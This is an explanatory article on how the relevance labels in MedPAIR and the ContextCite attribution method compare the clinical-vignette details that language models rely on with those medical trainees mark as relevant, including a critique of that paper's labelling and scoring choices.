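# Do language models and physicians find the same details relevant in clinical vignettes, and why does accuracy not show it?

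## Clinical vignettes, relevance and what accuracy counts

A clinical vignette is a short written account of a patient, usually followed by a question and a set of answer options. Medical schools and licensing boards use these questions to test students, and AI researchers use the same questions to test large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A fixed set of questions with an answer key is called a benchmark. A model's score on a benchmark is usually its accuracy, the percentage of questions on which it picks the option in the key.

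A doctor who reads a vignette leans on some sentences and passes over others. Whether a language model leans on the same ones is a separate matter from whether it picks the right option, and accuracy covers only the choice of option. An invented case makes the difference easier to see:

> A 61-year-old man comes to the emergency department because his right knee became hot, swollen and very painful overnight. He drives a school bus and had an appendectomy at 19. He drinks three or four beers most evenings. His temperature is 37.9 °C. Fluid from the knee contains needle-shaped crystals that are negatively birefringent under polarised light. No bacteria appear on a Gram stain, and cultures of the fluid stay sterile. Which diagnosis is most likely? (A) Gout (B) Pseudogout (C) Septic arthritis (D) Rheumatoid arthritis

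The answer is gout, and the crystals are the decisive finding. Needle-shaped crystals with that optical behaviour are made of a uric acid salt that causes gout. The crystals of pseudogout are typically rhomboid and show the opposite effect under polarised light. The sterile cultures help rule out a bacterial infection of the joint, which could also explain a hot knee with a mild fever. Ruling it out matters because such an infection can do lasting damage within days and can occur alongside gout. The bus and the appendix are background. The beer is partly relevant, since alcohol raises the risk of gout, but many drinkers don't have it.

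Gout is still a decent guess without the sentence about crystals, because a 61-year-old man who drinks beer and develops a hot joint overnight fits the textbook picture. A student who chose A from that picture alone would get the same mark as one who had used the crystals.

Real exam questions are built the same way. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reprints one about a two-month-old whose mother reports a fall from a changing table. The baby has bruises on the chest and back, bleeding in one eye, a pulse of 200 and a breathing rate of 70. The text also mentions a vacuum-assisted birth at 36 weeks. The answer key gives a CT scan of the head as the first step, though "involvement of social services" is tempting because the injuries suggest abuse. Of the four models in the study, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 chose the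 scan.

### The benchmarks and the scores of 2026

Most of the cases below come from five benchmarks. *MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) used all of them except MedQA to build a dataset in which medical students and other trainees marked how much each sentence of a case matters.

- MedQA: questions from professional medical board exams, 12,723 of them in English, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected. Researchers usually test models on a subset of 1,273, with four options each.
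- MMLU professional medicine: 272 four-option questions from Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a general exam for language models. MedPAIR's name for it is "precision medicine".
- Medbullets: about 300 cases from a question bank for students preparing for Steps 2 and 3 of the US licensing exam.
- JAMA Clinical Challenge: 1,034 long, detailed cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, with four options.
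- MedXpertQA: 2,450 text questions at the level of specialist board exams, with ten options, across 17 specialties.

Current language models get almost every MedQA question right. The best method that Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly. In October 2026 Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, gave the 1,273 test questions to a range of current models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 1,233 right, or 96.86%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 1,232. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports a *Nature Medicine* study in which NYU Langone researchers measured 97.4% for the slightly older Gemini 3.1 Pro on licensing-exam questions. Two AI products built for clinicians, from OpenEvidence and UpToDate,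 reached 89.6% and 88.4% in the same comparison. Vals AI has stopped adding new models to its public leaderboard, *MedQA* (2026), because nearly all recent ones score above 95%. The leaderboard's top entry, at 96.52%, is o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

Models have more room to improve on the other benchmarks. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models, and all scored lower on Medbullets than on MedQA; the best Medbullets score was 89.1%. MedXpertQA is harder still. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models and found a mean score of 78% on MedQA and 24% on MedXpertQA. Claude Fable 5 scored much higher than the MedXpertQA mean, with Okonkwo and colleagues measuring 66.1% on the questions it answered, or 57.7% if refusals count as errors. The available figure for the JAMA cases is old. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, scored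 68.5% on the JAMA cases in MedPAIR and 95.6% on the MMLU questions.

### What a high score leaves open

Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that a model earns the same point whether it reasons through the case, recognises the answer among the options, or remembers the question from its training data. When they withheld the options and asked for a free-text answer, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of that fall may be due to the questions more than the models, since a question that asks "which of the following" is a poor one without its list. To test for memorisation, they showed models only the options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, but their accuracy held up on the rest. Memorisation therefore probably does not explain most of the score, although a failed reconstruction does not prove that a model never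 saw the question.

The exam format also removes some of the doctor's work. Freyer and colleagues note that the four options narrow the problem before the model starts, and that exam questions assume the text contains enough information to decide. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) add in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* that the examiner has already assembled and completed the history that a clinician would have to draw out of a patient. They cite a randomised study with 1,298 members of the public. Three language models, all now old, identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers gave them the curated text. When members of the public described the same problems in their own words, the figure was below 34.5%.

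That gap mostly comes from having to get the details out of a patient, which a vignette does not test. Using the right details within a vignette is a narrower skill, because everything the reader needs is already on the page and the task is to weigh it against the details that don't matter. If models do this differently from clinicians even on tidy exam cases, untidy cases are unlikely to be easier.

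### Three meanings of relevance

"Relevant" can describe a detail that should matter to a competent clinician, one that a model labels relevant when prompted, or one that changes the model's answer. Much of the disagreement about the evidence arises because people switch between these meanings without noticing.

Which details should matter to a clinician depends on the question as much as on the case. If the question about the man with the swollen knee were "Which of his habits raises the risk of another attack?", the beer would matter and the cultures would not. Nobody can observe directly which details should matter, so researchers ask people with medical training to judge. In MedPAIR, 36 trainees labelled the relevance of sentences as high, low or irrelevant. Such labels are evidence of what should matter, but they can be wrong. Labellers could also disagree in good faith about the sterile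 cultures. One might call them essential because a missed infection is dangerous, while another might call them dispensable because the crystals already point to gout.

Self-reported relevance is the set of labels a model gives when a researcher asks for them. An explanation is a looser form of self-report. In its answer about the infant, Claude Fable 5 named the bruises, the bleeding in the eye, the racing pulse and the fast breathing, and did not mention the premature birth. Most clinicians would probably approve of that selection. But the explanation is also model output, and it may not describe why the model chose that option. Researchers use the term faithfulness for whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that determined its answer.

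Behavioural relevance is how much a model's answer changes when someone removes, hides or alters a sentence. It can be measured without asking the model to explain its answer. If someone replaces the needle-shaped crystals in the invented case with rhomboid, positively birefringent ones, the answer should change from gout to pseudogout. If the model still answers gout, the crystals did not determine its answer, even if its explanation mentions them. Deleting the crystal sentence is a less precise test, because a model or a doctor who had used the crystals might still answer gout from the remaining details. Context attribution methods try to measure this kind of influence by scoring each part of a text by its effect on the output.

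The three can differ in any combination. A model might label the crystals as highly relevant, as the trainees did, and still base its answer on the beer. Another might give strange labels but respond to every change in the findings as a good clinician would. Only the first model's behaviour is a concern for patients, although its labels would match the trainees' more closely.

### Four outcomes, two of which accuracy merges

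Comparing any one of these measures of what the model relied on with the clinical standard places each question in one of four cells, illustrated here with the swollen knee.

| | Model relies on the details a clinician would use | Model relies on other details |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Answers gout because of the crystals | Answers gout because the man is 61 and drinks beer |
| Wrong answer | Uses the crystals but mistakes them for those of pseudogout | Answers septic arthritis because of the fever |

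Sorting questions into two columns is a simplification, because a model and a clinician can partly agree about which details are relevant. If a model selects four of the five sentences a clinician considers key, a researcher needs a cut-off to decide which column the question belongs in.

Accuracy adds up the two cells in the top row. Now imagine two models, A and B, that each answer 100 questions.

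| | Correct, matching relevance | Correct, other details | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75 | 5 | 20 | 80% |
| Model B | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% |

Models A and B tie on a leaderboard, although 94% of model A's correct answers rest on the details a clinician would use, compared with only half of model B's. Higher accuracy does not remove this problem. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 1,233 MedQA questions correctly, but any proportion of those answers could rest on the details a clinician would use, and its 40 errors are little help in determining that proportion.

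Publishing an overall rate of agreement alongside accuracy would give only a range for how often a model answers correctly from details other than those physicians find relevant. If *a* is accuracy and *m* is the share of all questions, right or wrong, on which relevance matches, the share of questions answered this way lies between max(0, *a* − *m*) and min(*a*, 1 − *m*). With 80% accuracy and 60% agreement, it could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. Finding the exact share requires checking both relevance and correctness on each question. Hao and colleagues do a version of this by deleting the sentences that trainees marked as low relevance or irrelevant and counting how many correct answers turn wrong. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, now have much stronger successors.

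Whether model B's 40 answers are a defect depends on why B relied on details other than those the labellers marked. B may have learned exam writers' habits, such as mentioning beer mainly when the answer is gout, which would help little on a ward. If each model had to guess among four options wherever it had relied on other details, and kept its remaining answers, A's expected score would fall from 80 to about 76 and B's would fall to 50. But B may instead have found a sound route to the diagnosis that the labellers did not think of, since two good doctors can reach the same diagnosis from different findings, or the labellers may have made mistakes. In either case, B would lose nothing on the ward, and the mismatch would come from the labels.

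Researchers need to find out how often a language model answers clinical vignettes correctly by using details that a clinician would set aside, and whether it gets those vignettes wrong when the details change.

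## How medical trainees labelled the relevance of each sentence

To find out which details a clinician would set aside, Hao and colleagues had medical trainees label vignettes sentence by sentence in the spring of 2025. They describe the resulting dataset, MedPAIR, as the first open one of its kind for patient cases. The labels determine whether a model's use of a sentence later counts as sound or as a mistake, so small choices in the labelling procedure matter.

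### The questions and the trainees

The researchers randomly selected 2,000 questions from four benchmarks: 250 each from the MMLU professional medicine set and Medbullets, and 750 each from the JAMA Clinical Challenge and MedXpertQA. They excluded questions whose patient description had two sentences or fewer. The MMLU set and Medbullets are small, so the sample included most of their questions.

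Centaur Labs, a company that organises the labelling of medical data, supplied 36 trainees with a mean age of 26.4. Participants had to be at least medical students, but the published table lists only students, from first-years to fourth-years, including one on a combined MD/PhD programme. Hao and colleagues report the share who had passed Step 1, the first part of the US licensing exam, as 81.8% in the main text and 72.2% in the appendix. The lower figure is more believable, because 26 out of 36 is 72.2% and no whole number out of 36 gives 81.8%. On the project's website, Hao and colleagues sometimes wrongly call the same 36 people "physicians".

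Medical students spend years practising exam questions, so they were a reasonable choice for labelling part of the material. They were less suited to MedXpertQA, which includes questions from specialist board exams that doctors take years after medical school. The trainees correctly answered 84.2% of the MMLU questions but only 23.5% of those in MedXpertQA.

Each trainee read a vignette, picked an answer, and then labelled every sentence of the patient description. Trainees could skip questions they did not know how to answer, and they skipped about a fifth on average. At least three trainees worked on each question. They took an average of 3.28 minutes per question, and the vignettes in the final dataset average 21.3 sentences. That is about nine seconds per sentence, including the time to read the case and choose an answer.

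### The three labels

The table gives MedPAIR's definitions of the three labels and applies them to the man with the swollen knee.

| Label | Definition in brief | In the swollen-knee case |
|---|---|---|
| High relevance | Essential information that bears directly on the question; if it were missing or different, the answer would be significantly affected | The needle-shaped crystals |
| Low relevance | Background or minor clues that may help, although a reader could answer without them | The sterile cultures, the beer |
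| Irrelevant | Adds nothing to answering the question, so removing it would affect nobody's answer | The school bus, the appendectomy |

The trainees also had more specific guidance that varied with the type of question. For diagnosis questions, a sentence containing diagnostic criteria for the condition counted as highly relevant. For treatment questions, the reason for giving the treatment counted as highly relevant, and an earlier treatment that had failed counted as having low relevance.

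Under MedPAIR's instructions, trainees had to label findings that rule out other diagnoses as low relevance, although clinicians disagree about how relevant such findings are. A trainee who considered the sterile cultures essential would still have had to mark them low. Ruling out dangerous alternatives is a large part of emergency medicine, but by MedPAIR's standard, a model that used the cultures to do so would be relying on a low-relevance sentence. A researcher who kept only the high-relevance sentences would also remove the cultures.

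The rule can also conflict with the definition of high relevance. Suppose two of the four options fit every positive finding in a case, and only a normal test result separates them. The sentence reporting that result is highly relevant under the definition, because a different result would change the answer, but has low relevance under the rule, because it rules out an alternative. The instructions don't rank the rule above the definition or below it, so two trainees who both followed them could label the sentence differently.

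A board-certified physician reviewed the finished labels and found more medical and social history, and more negative findings, in the low-relevance text. "Noncontributory" was a typical word there. Part of this pattern probably comes from the guidance rather than the trainees' own judgement.

Hao and colleagues assume that a person could answer each question from its highly relevant sentences alone. But the trainees labelled each sentence separately, with the rest of the case in view, and removing several sentences might make a question unanswerable even if removing any one of them would not. If one sentence reported the needle-shaped crystals and another described a chalky deposit of uric acid salt on the man's ear, a reader could answer without either sentence but would need at least one of them.

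In one of the paper's examples, a 29-year-old woman has had low back pain for five days. Her new job involves miles of walking, the pain does not radiate, she has had no injury, and her only medication is oral contraceptives. The ten options are all disorders of the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine, and the listed answer is "right-on-right sacral torsion". The trainees' combined labels were high relevance for the opening sentence, low for the next two and irrelevant for the last. Keeping only the highly relevant sentence leaves a young woman with back pain, which fits all ten options. Even the full text, as printed, contains no examination findings and does not mention a side of the body, so it is hard to see how anyone could have worked out the answer from it.

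### Which responses counted

The trainees gave 6,224 responses, a little over three per question. The researchers kept labels only from the 2,918 responses (46.9%) that had the right answer. These covered 1,404 questions, so nearly 600 of the original 2,000 had no usable labels. The researchers also dropped 104 questions in which every sentence was highly relevant, because these had nothing to delete in later experiments. That left 1,300 questions.

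Most of the dropped questions came from MedXpertQA, where 318 of 750 (42%) made it into the final dataset, compared with 77% to 83% for the other three benchmarks. MedPAIR therefore contains relatively few of the questions that the trainees found hardest. Current models also still make many mistakes on MedXpertQA.

Discarding wrong responses makes sense, because their labels would be a poor guide to what matters. A trainee who has settled on septic arthritis, for example, will probably mark the fever as crucial and pay less attention to the crystals. But a right answer is weak evidence that a trainee used the right details, just as it is for a model. MedXpertQA questions have ten options, so a blind guess has a 10% chance of being right. If every trainee either knew the answer or guessed blindly, an accuracy of 23.5% would mean that they knew 15% of the answers and guessed another 8.5% correctly.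 More than a third of the MedXpertQA responses that passed the filter would then be lucky guesses. The real share is probably lower, because trainees could skip questions they did not know. Still, some of the labels in MedPAIR almost certainly come from trainees who did not know why their answer was right.

Choosing a diagnosis before labelling the sentences may also have affected the labels. A trainee who has just chosen gout rereads the text knowing what to look for, and may mark sentences that point to gout as relevant more readily than the rest. The guidance on ruling out other diagnoses reinforces this tendency. King, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Eye Tracking to Prioritize Relevant Medical Record Data*, raise a similar concern about intensive care records. They warn that memory and attention can bias what doctors mark as relevant when researchers ask them afterwards,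 and they tested eye tracking as an alternative.

The discarded responses could show how much a trainee's choice of answer affects their relevance labels. Many of the vignettes probably have labels from trainees who chose different answers, but Hao and colleagues do not report comparing them.

### Combining the labels

After the filter, each question had between one and three usable responses. The researchers converted the labels to numbers (1 for high, 0.5 for low and 0 for irrelevant) and averaged them for each sentence. They classed sentences averaging above 0.66 as highly relevant, those between 0.33 and 0.66 as low relevance, and those below 0.33 as irrelevant. They also published a list of the category each combination of labels should produce.

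| Trainees' labels | Average | Result by the cut-offs | Result in the published list |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, irrelevant | 0.667 | High | High |
| High, low, low | 0.667 | High | High |
| High, low, irrelevant | 0.5 | Low | Low |
| High, irrelevant, irrelevant | 0.333 | Low | Irrelevant |
| Low, low, irrelevant | 0.333 | Low | Irrelevant |
| High, low | 0.75 | High | High |
| Low, irrelevant | 0.25 | Irrelevant | Low |

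This rule is an average, although Hao and colleagues call it a majority vote, and the two methods can give different labels. If one trainee marks a sentence high and two mark it low, its average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.667. That is just over the cut-off, so the sentence is labelled highly relevant even though two of the three trainees thought a reader could do without it. A real majority vote would label it low, as would a cut-off of 0.67. When two trainees split between high and low, the sentence is also labelled high. The rule therefore favours keeping sentences.

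The published list contradicts the cut-offs for three of the combinations in the table, each time over whether the label should be low or irrelevant. These conflicts don't affect an experiment that deletes sentences with either label, but they could change the results of a comparison that uses all three labels.

Where only one trainee answered correctly, that trainee's labels became the standard. The paper does not give the number of such questions. The 2,918 right responses average 2.1 per question, so the number could be anywhere from 0 to 647. Most of them are probably hard questions. If three trainees each had an independent 23.5% chance of answering a MedXpertQA question correctly, about three-quarters of the questions that anyone got right would have exactly one right response. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because trainees tend to find the same questions easy. Still,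 many of the MedXpertQA labels are probably the opinion of a single student who spent a few minutes on the case.

### The survey and the physician's review

Of the 36 trainees, 29 filled in a survey afterwards, in which 72.4% said they were moderately confident in their relevance labels and 58.6% found the task moderately ambiguous. Their confidence may not be a reliable measure of label quality, since they expected to answer 63.5% of the questions correctly but fewer than half of all responses were correct. On average, they recognised only 8.6% of the questions from before the study, so few of the labels probably came from remembering a published explanation.

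Hao and colleagues call the labels a "gold standard" in the main text but "consensus-based approximations rather than definitive ground truth" in the appendix. The second description is more accurate, although a question with only one usable response has no consensus.

The physician who reviewed the labels also checked 30 randomly chosen questions in more detail. The paper gives the reviewer's initials as HJ, which match those of Hyewon Jeong, one of its authors. HJ compared each original vignette with the shortened version, sorted the deleted sentences into themes such as redundant details and uninformative history, and assessed whether the remaining text still led to the correct answer. The paper describes the themes but doesn't report how many questions passed. Even a perfect result on 30 questions would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10% across the dataset. Approving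 finished labels is also easier than producing them, and a physician who labelled the same vignettes without seeing the trainees' work might have chosen quite different sentences.

### How far experienced clinicians agree

MedPAIR has no figure for how often the trainees agreed with one another, and no set of labels from practising physicians to compare with theirs. Studies of related tasks give some idea of how far experienced doctors agree about which details matter. Several of them use Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two people that corrects for chance:

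κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

The closest comparison comes from intensive care at the Mayo Clinic. In *Customized Reference Ranges for Laboratory Values Decrease False Positive Alerts* (Kilickaya, Schmickl and colleagues, 2014), two board-certified specialists read the problem lists of 37 patients and separately marked which of the patients' 1,341 laboratory results they would want an alert about. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.39. After a third specialist settled the disagreements, 71 results (5.3%) were marked.

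When so few items matter, two people can agree on almost all of them and still disagree about which ones matter. If each specialist had marked 71 results, a kappa of 0.39 would mean that they agreed on about 94% of all results but had only about 30 marked results in common. Kilickaya and colleagues think much of the disagreement reflects different thresholds for ordering more tests or starting treatment. Disagreement about when to act is less of an issue for students answering an exam question.

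Other tasks produced somewhat higher figures. In *Finding Important Terms for Patients in Their Electronic Health Records*, physicians marked the terms that were most important for patients to understand and reached a kappa of 0.51. In *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, clinicians kept 77.1% of the sentence labels they reviewed, but they could see the existing labels, which tends to raise agreement. King and colleagues had four intensive care physicians mark the relevant items in each of 18 cases. They report no agreement figure, but they found differences between physicians on the same case, which they attribute partly to experience.

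Doctors can also agree about a patient while disagreeing about which details matter. Hancock, Mason and Murphy (2012), in *Using the method of judgement analysis to address variations*, gave eight British hospital doctors the same 45 short cases and asked whether each patient had suspected heart failure. The cases varied eight findings, such as the chest X-ray and the heart rate. The researchers estimated the weight each doctor gave each finding from the doctor's yes and no answers, so they measured behavioural relevance in people. The doctors also rated the importance of various factors for diagnosing heart failure in general, but those ratings were not used to calculate the weights below. The weights for each group add up to 100 across all eight findings, and the table shows the four findings with the largest differences.

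| Finding | Consultants (3) | Middle-grade doctors (3) | Junior doctors (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray of the lungs | 26.0 | 5.7 | 42.9 |
| Heart rate | 22.4 | 4.4 | 10.5 |
| Crackles in the lungs | 9.0 | 23.7 | 3.7 |
| History of ischaemic heart disease | 3.4 | 22.4 | 6.0 |

Consultants, the most senior doctors in the British system, relied most on the X-ray and the heart rate. The middle-grade doctors gave those two findings little weight and relied on the crackles and the patient's history. The juniors' weights looked more like the consultants', but the consultants agreed on the diagnosis more often with the middle-grade doctors (κ = 0.47) than with the juniors (κ = 0.23). This could easily be chance, because the study had only eight doctors and did not statistically test the differences in weights. The consultants did not agree much among themselves either (κ = 0.25). But if the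 pattern holds in larger groups, a model that relies on different details from a trainee does not necessarily diagnose less accurately.

How much weight doctors give a detail also depends on the question they are answering, as the swollen-knee case suggested. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, Irish general practitioners assessing patients with chronic low back pain gave more weight to current pain and mobility when rating severity, and more to motivation when predicting future disability. MedPAIR handles this well because the trainees labelled each sentence for its relevance to a particular question.

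These studies don't show how much physicians would agree with the trainees in MedPAIR. The trainees may have agreed with each other more than the Mayo Clinic specialists did, because exam vignettes are tidier than intensive care records and all the trainees used the same written definitions, but their inexperience could have made them agree less. Even if agreement was high, the labels could be wrong, because a striking but irrelevant detail can mislead several doctors at once.

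Knowing how often the trainees agreed with each other would help in judging the models' scores. In MedPAIR, the models' concordance with the trainees ranged from 44.9% to 65.9%. If two trainees typically gave the same label to 90% of sentences, every model would be far behind, but if they matched on only 65%, the best model would agree with a trainee about as often as another trainee would.

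## How a model's view of relevance is estimated

Hao and colleagues got relevance labels for the models in two ways. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the sentences itself, which gives self-reported relevance. For three models that anyone can download and run (Alibaba's Qwen-14B and Qwen-72B and Meta's Llama-70B), they used ContextCite, a context attribution method that estimates behavioural relevance by removing sentences and measuring the effect on the answer.

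GPT-4o's labels matched the trainees' less often than Llama-70B's did. Because no model was tested with both methods, the published results cannot show whether the difference comes from the models or from the methods.

### Asking the model for labels

GPT-4o received the same instructions as the trainees, so it had to choose an answer and then label every sentence. Hao and colleagues ran this prompt three times for each question and kept the majority label.

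Giving models and physicians the same instructions makes the comparison fairer, but some of the agreement will then come from following the same rules, such as the rule to rate findings that rule out other diagnoses as low in relevance.

Repeating the prompt and taking the majority label reduces random variation. If a model gives a sentence its usual label 80% of the time, and the runs are independent, the majority label from three runs will be the usual one about 90% of the time. Repetition does not correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

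With one high label and two low ones, a sentence would be labeled low for GPT-4o under a true majority vote, but the averaging rule labeled it high for the trainees. However, Hao and colleagues use the same name for both procedures, so they may have averaged GPT-4o's labels too.

### ContextCite step by step

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) looks for the parts of a text that cause a model to give a particular response, which can differ from the parts that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and answers wrongly as a result, that sentence should get a high score even though nothing in the text supports the answer.

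The method has five steps:

1. Give the model the full text and the question, and record its response.
2. Create shortened versions of the text by keeping or dropping each sentence at random, with a 50% chance of each. The question stays the same.
3. For each version, compute the probability *p* that the model would give the original response, and convert it to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present: log-odds ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …, where *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it is missing.
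5. Use each weight *wᵢ* as the score of sentence *i*.

Suppose the swollen-knee case had only four sentences, one each on the presentation (a 61-year-old man whose knee swelled up overnight), the school bus, the beer and the crystals. Given all four, the model answers gout. The table gives invented results for six shortened versions.

| Sentences kept | Probability of answering gout | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
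| Presentation | 50% | 0.0 |
| Presentation, bus | 50% | 0.0 |
| Presentation, beer | 62% | 0.5 |
| Bus | 27% | −1.0 |
| Bus, crystals | 92% | 2.5 |
| Beer, crystals | 95% | 3.0 |

Adding the bus to the presentation doesn't change the log-odds, so the bus has a weight of 0. Adding the beer instead raises them by 0.5. With only the bus, the log-odds are −1.0. Adding the crystals raises them to 2.5, a weight of 3.5, and adding the presentation instead raises them to 0.0, a weight of 1.0. The starting value *b* is −1.0, a probability of 27%, which is close to a blind guess among four options. With these weights, the predicted log-odds for the version with only the beer and the crystals are −1.0 + 0.5 + 3.5 = 3.0.

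Log-odds make this addition possible. The crystals raise the probability of gout by 65 percentage points when the bus is the only other detail, but by 47 points when the presentation is, because the probability then starts at 50% and has less room to rise. In log-odds, both increases are 3.5.

Real results never fit a straight line exactly, so ContextCite chooses the weights that give the smallest squared error plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, a technique called LASSO. The penalty sets the weights of sentences with little effect to exactly zero, so the fit is called sparse. An average MedPAIR vignette of 21 sentences has about two million possible shortened versions, but if only a few sentences matter, a small sample is enough to estimate the weights. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

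### What the scores leave out

Hao and colleagues ran ContextCite with a prompt that allowed the model to reply only with "Answer:" and a letter, so the scores describe each sentence's influence on the choice of letter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that ContextCite may not trace a statement back to the source text if it follows from the model's own earlier words, as when a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. A letter at the end of a long explanation would have the same problem, which the letter-only prompt avoids. But current models usually reason before they answer, and they may use different sentences when they do.

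Removing sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. If a vignette reads "Her sister came with her. She has lupus", removing the first sentence makes it sound as if the patient has lupus. And if a model has memorized a question from its training data, it may choose the same letter whatever the vignette contains, so every sentence would score near zero.

ContextCite works only from the probability of the model's response. Hao and colleagues are mistaken when they write that its scores "approximate the model's attention distribution across sentences". Attention is a mechanism inside the model that sets how much the processing of each word draws on earlier words, and ContextCite does not measure it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with a method that scores sentences by attention. The attention scores were nearly as good as ContextCite's at finding influential sentences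 for one small model, Llama-3-8B, but much worse for another, Phi-3-mini.

The difference shows up in medical questions too. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) added a distractor to each MedQA question and tried several ways of finding the sentence that had misled the model, so they could block its effect. For two models with 8 billion parameters, choosing the sentence with ContextCite gave an accuracy within one point of testing every sentence directly, while choosing it by average attention did at least two points worse. The attention method's accuracy also varied by up to 13.4 points depending on where the distractor was, while ContextCite stayed close to the direct test at every position.

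This is good evidence that ContextCite can find a single influential sentence. But clinical vignettes more typically contain several findings that each contribute a little, and these are harder to identify than a planted distractor.

### Turning scores into labels

To compare ContextCite's numerical scores with the trainees' labels, Hao and colleagues converted the scores into labels. If the trainees had marked *k* sentences in a vignette as highly relevant, the *k* sentences with the highest ContextCite scores became the model's highly relevant sentences. The researchers then divided the rest by score into low relevance and irrelevant.

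In the four-sentence case, the scores are 3.5 for the crystals, 1.0 for the presentation, 0.5 for the beer and 0 for the bus. If the trainees marked the crystals and the presentation high, *k* would be 2 and the model would agree with them completely. If they also marked the beer high, the model would still agree completely, although it scores the beer a seventh as high as the crystals.

The rule gives the model the same number of highly relevant sentences as the trainees, so it can't show when a model relies on one sentence where the trainees needed five. GPT-4o could mark any number of sentences high, which gave it an extra way to disagree with the trainees. The rule also produces some agreement by chance. If the trainees marked 10 of 21 sentences high, a random ranking would on average put nearly half of those 10 in its top 10.

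The ranking also misplaces evidence against the chosen answer. Suppose the man's fever makes the model less confident in gout because it suggests an infection. The fever would then have a negative score, perhaps −0.8, and would rank below the school bus. The matching rule would treat it as one of the least relevant sentences, even though removing it would change the model's confidence more than removing the beer. Ranking the sentences by the absolute value of their scores would avoid this.

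A trainee's labels for a question counted only if the trainee had answered it correctly, but Hao and colleagues describe no such filter for the models. Llama-70B answered 14.9% of the MedXpertQA questions correctly. ContextCite explains the answer a model gave, so for most of those questions it would have identified the sentences behind a wrong option. Comparing those sentences with the ones that led trainees to the right option partly measures the model's accuracy again.

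The ranking can also depend on very small differences. In MedPAIR, the average ContextCite score fell from about 0.33 at the start of a vignette to 0.22 a tenth of the way through, then stayed between 0.20 and 0.25. If these are unscaled weights, including a typical sentence multiplied the odds of the chosen letter by only about 1.25. Hao and colleagues see the flat profile as a sign that ContextCite misses distinctions the trainees made. Averaging over many vignettes hides peaks that occur in different places, but this probably doesn't fully explain the flat profile, because the trainees' labels varied more with position after the same averaging.

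When scores are this close, their order may depend on which shortened versions ContextCite happened to draw. In *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the rankings were only moderately stable when the number of versions doubled from 64 to 128, so the researchers reported only averages across many questions. Averaging does not correct a measure of agreement, however, because random errors in each ranking push the agreement towards the level expected by chance.

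### Findings that can replace each other

Removing sentences is an unreliable test when two findings support the same diagnosis. Suppose again that the man with the swollen knee also has a chalky deposit on his ear, and that either the deposit or the crystals would be enough for the model to answer gout. Removing only one of these findings would not change the answer, so neither would appear relevant when tested alone.

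| Sentences kept | Probability of answering gout | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Crystals and deposit | 98% | 4 |
| Crystals only | 98% | 4 |
| Deposit only | 98% | 4 |
| Neither | 50% | 0 |

Removing either the crystals or the deposit alone does not change the model's answer, but removing both makes it little better than a coin toss. A researcher who removed one sentence at a time would wrongly conclude that the model used neither.

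ContextCite does better because some of its shortened versions lack both sentences. The crystals add 4 to the log-odds when the deposit is missing and nothing when it is present, so the best-fitting weight is the average, 2. The deposit also gets 2, so the two findings split the 4 that either would have received alone.

The scores fall quickly as more findings are added. If *m* findings can replace each other, each one matters only in the versions that lack all the others, and its score is 4 / 2^(*m* − 1). Three findings would score 1 each, and four would score 0.5 each. Four convincing signs in a classic case of gout could therefore each score the same as the beer, a minor risk factor. The trainees would probably mark all four high because they are diagnostic criteria. The scores would then suggest a disagreement even if the model and the trainees had used the evidence in the same way.

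Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their linear model may fail when several sentences contain the same information. They suggest setting aside some of the shortened versions and checking whether the scores predict their results. In the example, the fitted line is wrong by 1 for every row of the table, which would be a sign that the linear model fits poorly.

Yuan and colleagues measured the problem in long documents such as financial reports, where the same figure often appears in both a chart and the text. They ran ContextCite on a small model, Qwen3-4B. When a fact appeared only once, the passage containing it ranked 2.7th on average. When there was a copy elsewhere, the original passage ranked 13th and got about a third of the score. All the copies together got about as much as a single passage normally would, so the credit was split among them, as in the gout example.

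They also tested four models, including OpenAI's recent GPT-6.1 Sol, by hiding passages directly. Each model had correctly answered 25 to 32 questions that had a copied fact. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of these answers stayed correct when the researchers hid the original passage but became wrong when they hid every copy. Testing one passage at a time would have missed the model's dependence on the fact in all these cases. The samples were small, but the effect was large in all four models.

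Vignettes seldom repeat a fact, but they often contain several signs of the same disease, which can have the same effect as repetition. Detecting this effect requires removing findings together as well as separately. Interaction analysis is based on this idea.

### When a model's labels and behaviour differ

Self-reported relevance avoids the redundancy problem, because a model can label both the crystals and the deposit as highly relevant. However, the labels may not show which details determined its answer.

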